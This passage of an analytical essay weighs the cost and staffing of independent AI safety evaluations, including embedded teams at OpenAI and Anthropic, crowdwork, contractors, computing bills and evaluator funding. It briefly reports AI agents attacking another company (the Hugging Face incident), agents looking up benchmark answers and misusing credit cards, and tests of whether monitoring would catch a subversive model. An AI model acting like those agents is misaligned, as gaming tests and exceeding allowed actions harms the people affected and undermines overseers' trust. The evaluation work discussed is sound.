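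Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

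Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also think it has retreated from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, who quotes all three, notes that they had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation and that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they probably make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors. The three may have reason to resent OpenAI, but critics can also cite Transluce, which agreed to the terms and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

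OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved. This is a reasonable defence of starting with pilots, but not of describing them as employee-like. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. In that case, OpenAI could get two person-years of expert work and still not know whether its safeguards would catch a subversive model.

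### When six people may be too few

At Anthropic, where METR has much wider access, the number of people may become the limit instead. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replies that large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures that regulators have refined over decades.

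He is right that they can't read everything, but a sample can still reveal a lot about common problems. If a fraction *p* of a company's records contain a certain fault and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one record in 100 has the fault, reading 300 records gives a 95% chance of finding it. At an hour per record, six people could do that in just over six working days. If only one record in 10,000 has the fault, reading 300 gives a 3% chance. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 30,000 records, which would take them two and a half years. They could do better by searching where they expect faults, but this depends on knowing the company well and on nobody having falsified the records.

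Krell wants Anthropic to increase the number of embedded researchers as its models become more capable. METR couldn't easily supply many more, because six people were already about a sixth of its roughly 35 employees in July and it was having trouble hiring. So a shortage of qualified people can become an obstacle almost as soon as a developer stops restricting access.

Developers can move people faster than outside teams can. Anthropic reportedly shifted about 150 of its product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. That is 25 times the size of METR's team there, and about four times METR's entire staff. Anthropic didn't have to recruit these engineers, negotiate their access or teach them its systems from scratch, because they already worked there.

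The transfer suggests that a developer can find capable engineers for safety-related work by giving up some product development. But securing a computer system is a different job from evaluating a model, and Anthropic's employees can't provide an independent check on Anthropic. They could still save the outside team a lot of time by building searchable records or answering its questions. OpenAI's staff gave similar help during the Hugging Face investigation by collecting extra data at a very busy time.

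### The demand that governments could create

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. If each of the six companies hosted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total, roughly METR's whole staff in July.

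They might well settle for less, because the accord is voluntary. Anthropic's summary of it also seems to cover a general auditing firm with little experience of testing AI models. Anthropic is already working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. A large consultancy can probably find 36 people much sooner than METR, but they would still need training to recognise a misleading evaluation.

State laws could create steadier demand. Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. The 2025 draft of California's AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state. The original version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Enrolment makes auditors easier to find and hold to account, but it doesn't ensure that they are competent. Approval could do more for quality if the state tested applicants' skills, though a strict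 test would reduce the number of people available in the first years.

Annual audits might require more evaluators if they are all due at the same time. Suppose that ten developers each need an audit as large as Apollo's pilot, which took two person-years. If the audits are spread evenly over the year, 20 full-time people can do them all. If they must all be done in the same three months, they require 80 people, who would have much less to do afterwards. Staggering the deadlines would therefore be a cheap way for a state to ease a shortage of evaluators.

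Investigations are harder to schedule. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. At 18 person-days on site for each, outsiders would need about six person-years to investigate all 80, though most were probably simpler than the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can't predict when the next serious incident will happen, so they would have to keep a few experienced people free or pull them off other work.

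## What volunteers, contractors and full-time teams cost

An evaluator that keeps experienced people available for the next incident has to pay them while they wait. Crowdworkers cost nothing between tasks, but few of them could work out why one company's AI agents attacked another company. The two kinds of labour differ so much that comparing their prices requires several assumptions.

### Three prices for human testing

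In Anthropic's 2022 crowdwork, Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. At those rates, all 38,961 attacks would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000, not counting Amazon's commission or the researchers' time.

Contractors cost more. In November 2025, a listing on the website Effective Altruism invited people to red-team a leading developer's unreleased products for a firm called Trajectory Labs. The work was remote and full-time for two months, at $50 to $80 an hour. Eight 40-hour weeks come to 320 hours, which would cost $16,000 to $25,600. (The website notes that AI wrote the listing, so some details may be wrong.)

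The cost of a full-time team can only be roughly estimated. The six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI for four months will work a total of two person-years. If they earn $400,000 to $500,000 a year, and taxes, benefits, office space and management add 30%, the assignment costs $1.04 million to $1.3 million. These salaries fall within the range METR advertises for researchers and are not Apollo's own figures. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. At salaries of $200,000, the same assignment would cost $520,000.

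| | Crowdworkers (2022) | Contractor (2025) | Full-time team (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | one conversation | one person, two months | six people, four months |
| Pay | $7.50–9.50 per five conversations | $50–80 an hour | $400,000–500,000 a year (assumed) |
| Extra employment costs | none | none | 30% (assumed) |
| Hours | 0.1 | 320 | 4,160 |
| Total | $1.50–1.90 | $16,000–25,600 | $1.04–1.3 million |
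| Cost per hour | $15–19 | $50–80 | $250–313 |

The crowdworkers' hourly figure assumes two sets an hour, the slowest pace Ganguli and colleagues mention. At that pace, the whole crowd worked about 3,900 hours, close to the 4,160 hours Apollo's team will work. On these assumptions, Apollo's time would cost 14 to 22 times as much as the crowd's. Contractors at Trajectory's rates would charge $208,000 to $333,000 for 4,160 hours, if enough of them could do the work.

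### What unpaid testers cost the organiser

An organiser who pays volunteers nothing still has to recruit them, answer their questions, check their reports and remove the duplicates. Suppose that 200 volunteers give ten hours each and send in 600 reports. Of these, 200 are valid, and they describe 50 distinct weaknesses. The organiser's staff might spend their time like this:

| Task | Assumption | Staff hours |
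|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and setting up | half an hour per volunteer | 100 |
| Supervising | a fixed amount | 80 |
| Checking reports | 15 minutes each | 150 |
| Removing duplicates | ten minutes per valid report | 33 |

If staff cost $100 an hour, these 363 hours cost about $36,300, or $18 for each hour the volunteers work. That is roughly what Anthropic paid its crowdworkers. Paid crowdworkers also need recruiting and checking, so in an exercise like this one they would cost about double their pay.

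The total cost rises if only a specialist can tell whether a report is valid. If the specialist charges $250 an hour, the total would be about $59,000, or nearly $1,200 for each distinct weakness. An organiser on a small budget might therefore do better to turn some volunteers away.

### Computing bills

Testing an agent also means paying for the model it runs on, because each step of a task requires at least one call to it. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each.

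Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the cost per task on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, ranged from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and scaffold. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost in June 2026 of running three leading models once through each of five agent benchmarks. The cheapest of the 15 runs cost $64 and the most expensive cost $2,270.

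It isn't clear that the cost per task is rising. The median on SWE-bench Verified was $3.26 per task in Ndzomga's data, while the three newer models in Shi and colleagues' study cost between $1.43 and $1.87. On GAIA, a test of general assistance, the median was $0.85, but one of the newer models cost $7.91. The scaffolds differed as well as the models, so the comparisons are rough.

Evaluators seem to need more runs. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. Repeating the test averages out some of this, but halving the random error takes four times as many runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running the Kapoor and Stroebl tests eight times at about $320,000. It also prices PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce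 20 research papers from scratch, at about $9,500 a run.

| What the evaluator runs | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| One agent, seven benchmarks, median costs | about $790 |
| One agent, the same seven, highest recorded costs | about $7,600 |
| One agent, PaperBench | about $9,500 |
| Three leading models, five benchmarks (June 2026) | about $11,500 |
| Nine models, nine benchmarks (2025) | about $40,000 |
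| The same, eight times | about $320,000 |

Whether computing now costs as much as staff depends on the work. For $1.04 million, the lower estimate for Apollo's team, an evaluator could run the most expensive of the three leading models through all five benchmarks about 180 times, so people probably still cost more than computing for a team that mostly runs standard tests. But three runs of PaperBench cost $28,500, more than Trajectory would pay a contractor for two months.

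When agents do most of the reading, computing can easily become the largest expense, as in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the full-time rates above, three people's time for six days cost $36,000 to $45,000. Even if all three worked on nothing else for the four weeks until they published, their time would have cost $120,000 to $150,000. The free computing credits from OpenAI were worth $400,000, about three times as much, though they probably cost OpenAI less than that to provide.

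Evaluators can reduce these costs, though the methods suit leaderboards better than safety tests. Ndzomga suggests running only the tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on a task, the information the task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and only about 0.05 when *p* is 5%. The rule removes 44–70% of the tasks and mostly preserves agents' rankings, but it makes estimates of their scores noticeably worse. An evaluator needs the score to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The rule also removes the tasks that earlier agents nearly always failed, where a new ability would first appear.

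Shi and colleagues instead stop an attempt as soon as its outcome looks certain. On SWE-bench Verified, their method saved 26% of the steps and changed an agent's score by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The method learns from other agents' runs on the same benchmark, so it can't help with a new test. Anyone looking for misbehaviour would also want to see what the agent would have done if the method hadn't stopped it.

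An evaluator who knows which agent set-up to choose can run many more tests on the same budget. Hugging Face mentions a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between set-ups.

Some costs are harder to avoid. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, about as much as Apollo's six people. Extra money may not help a tester whose access is limited. Axios reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap.

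### Cost per new finding

A cheap hour is no bargain if it produces nothing new. A better measure is

cost per valid new finding = (pay + computing + organiser's costs) / distinct confirmed weaknesses

If novices cost $15 an hour and experts cost $250, experts are better value only if they work more than about 17 times as fast. On the hypothetical robust system from earlier, experts are a hundred times as fast, so a finding costs $25,000 from experts and $150,000 from novices. On the weak system, experts are only four times as fast, so a finding costs $1,250 from experts and $300 from novices.

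On the weak system, the novices' fourfold cost advantage almost disappears after accounting for duplicate reports and checking. The 1,000 novices earn $150,000 and send in 500 reports, which cover practically all of the system's 50 flaws. The five experts earn $200,000 and send in 160 reports, which cover about 48. If an expert spends half an hour checking each report, checking adds $62,500 for the novices and $20,000 for the experts. Each distinct flaw then costs about $4,250 to find with novices and $4,600 with experts.

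Published data rarely include everything needed to calculate the cost per distinct weakness found. For Anthropic's crowdwork, outsiders know the pay rates and can read the attacks, but they would have to count the distinct weaknesses themselves and guess how many hours the researchers spent on the project. Gray Swan's prize money came to $2.77 per successful attack in spring 2025 and $4.63 late that year. These figures leave out the cost of the staff who built the scenarios and count near-copies of the same attack as separate successes.

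Kapoor and Stroebl come fairly close to reporting the full cost of a finding in capability evaluations. They published the computing cost and the complete logs, in which they found some agents that looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task and others that misused credit cards while booking flights. Other researchers can search the same logs for more problems without paying to repeat the runs. To calculate the full cost, they would still need to know how long the team spent building the software and reading the logs.

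METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring took one person, whose time would cost $30,000 to $37,500 at the full-time rates above. METR found new weaknesses, so adding the computing bill and dividing by the number of weaknesses would give a usable cost per weakness. But finding a fault in the system that monitors all of a company's agents is worth far more than finding a rude chatbot reply, and a simple count gives them equal weight.

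Cost per finding is also misleading when a careful test finds nothing. If Apollo's team finds no sign of subversion, the cost per finding is infinite, even though OpenAI and the public may have learned something important. The cost of ruling out a fault is a better measure for this kind of work. A 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in one record in 100 takes 300 hours of reading, which costs $75,000 to $94,000 at the full-time rates, whether or not the reviewers find anything.

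### Fixed costs and idle time

Anyone who tests an unreleased model has to keep secrets, which costs money before the first test begins. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR can reuse the same rules and systems for every test, while volunteers would have to set up something similar for a single exercise or rely on the developer to do it.

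If fixed costs are F a year, each test adds v, and the team runs n tests, the average cost of a test is

F/n + v

Suppose security, legal work and software cost $600,000 a year, and each test adds $50,000. A team that runs two tests a year pays $350,000 per test, while one that runs 20 pays $80,000.

Knowledge is harder to share than software. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR researchers embedded at Anthropic work separately from the rest of METR. Even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR may have to learn some things twice as a result.

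Contractors are useful when the work comes in bursts. Suppose a specialist costs $520,000 a year to employ, or $400 an hour as a contractor. The contractor is cheaper for less than 1,300 hours of work a year, about 62% of a full-time job. If developers offer ten testing periods of five days each, the contractor works 400 hours and costs $160,000. An employee would cost $360,000 more, which makes sense only if the employee does enough useful work between testing periods, such as building the next test.

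When an organisation hires contractors, they bear the cost of idle time instead of the organisation. Someone who earns $25,600 for two months with Trajectory and then spends a month looking for work has averaged about $53 an hour over the three months, instead of the $80 rate. People with savings or another income can accept that more easily.

Each new contractor also has to learn the developer's systems. If that takes 40 hours, it uses up an eighth of a two-month contract.

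### Who pays the evaluators

Developers have the most money and can pay for an evaluation as soon as they want one, but they also have an interest in the result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They consider small evaluators particularly vulnerable because losing one large client could ruin them. They also warn about evaluators who hold shares in a developer or hope to work there later.

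Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty has some of these problems. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic pays for the work directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Faculty belongs to Accenture, which also makes money from Anthropic's products, so a damning report from Faculty could hurt its parent company's business. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025) describes a new Accenture business unit in which about 30,000 people would learn to use Claude.

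Clubic reports that Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include financial and operational independence. It is hard to see how an evaluator that Anthropic pays fully meets them, though Accenture is at least too large to depend on Anthropic's evaluation fees.

Donor funding avoids the direct conflict of being paid by the company under evaluation, but it can bring other conflicts. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. It also reports that METR employs former staff of the companies it evaluates. METR says it tries to reduce its conflicts of interest and discloses the remaining ones in its assessments. A shared background is weaker evidence of bias than a payment, and is hard to avoid when so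 few people understand these systems.

Governments can fund evaluators directly, as the British government does, or create a market for them. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 includes such a scheme, and California's governor signed two related bills in September. Under licensing, developers could still choose and pay the organisation that tests them, as companies choose their accountants. Freedman wants government oversight because he fears that evaluators would otherwise start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients.

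An industry levy would weaken the link between a particular report and a particular payment. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV are a partial precedent. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

For AI, a levy could be small. At the assumed salaries, six evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $19 million to $23 million a year, or $3 million to $4 million per company if split equally, excluding computing costs. CNBC notes that leading AI labs have raised tens of billions. But a company could stop paying a voluntary levy after a bad report. Making the levy compulsory would require a law, and someone other than the companies would have to choose the evaluators.

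### Refusing developers' money or selling services

METR doesn't accept compensation for assessing risks, so it can publish an unwelcome finding without losing income. But this also means that growing demand raises its costs without bringing in revenue. Keeping six researchers at one developer for a year would cost METR $3.1 million to $3.9 million at the assumed salaries. If it did the same at all six signatories, the $71 million that donors have committed would last three to four years, with nothing left for other research.

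METR isn't fully independent either, because it relies on developers for access and free computing. It could have paid for the $400,000 of computing for the Hugging Face investigation, which is less than a researcher costs per year, but access is harder to replace. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

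Vals AI, a startup that builds benchmarks for particular industries, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. METR grew from 30 to about 35 between April and July. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Vals needs different skills and started smaller, but it suggests that organizations with money can still hire quickly in some parts of the field. A startup can also offer employees shares, which METR can't.

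At the salaries assumed above, $40 million would pay 30 people for two to two and a half years. After that, Vals would need either enough revenue to cover its costs or more investment. If much of that revenue comes from developers whose models it tests, Vals could lose a customer over a harsh result. Selling to banks, hospitals and other users of AI would reduce this problem, but those customers may care more about which model does their work best than about whether a developer could lose control of one.

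Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." He thinks evaluators need a viable business model, and he asks whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will stop getting business.

Most of the field can be short of money even though METR complains that it has money but can't find people, because other organisations can't use METR's money. Suppose ten organisations do this work, one with $71 million and the other nine with $2 million each. At METR's cost per person, each of the nine can afford three or four people. The rich one has unfilled posts and can fill some of them quickly by hiring from the other nine, but that leaves the field no larger.

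Steady income across the field would also give people more reason to train, because they could expect to find jobs at more than one employer. A legal requirement for regular evaluations, with reliable funding, would probably do more to encourage people to train than one organisation's successful fundraising.
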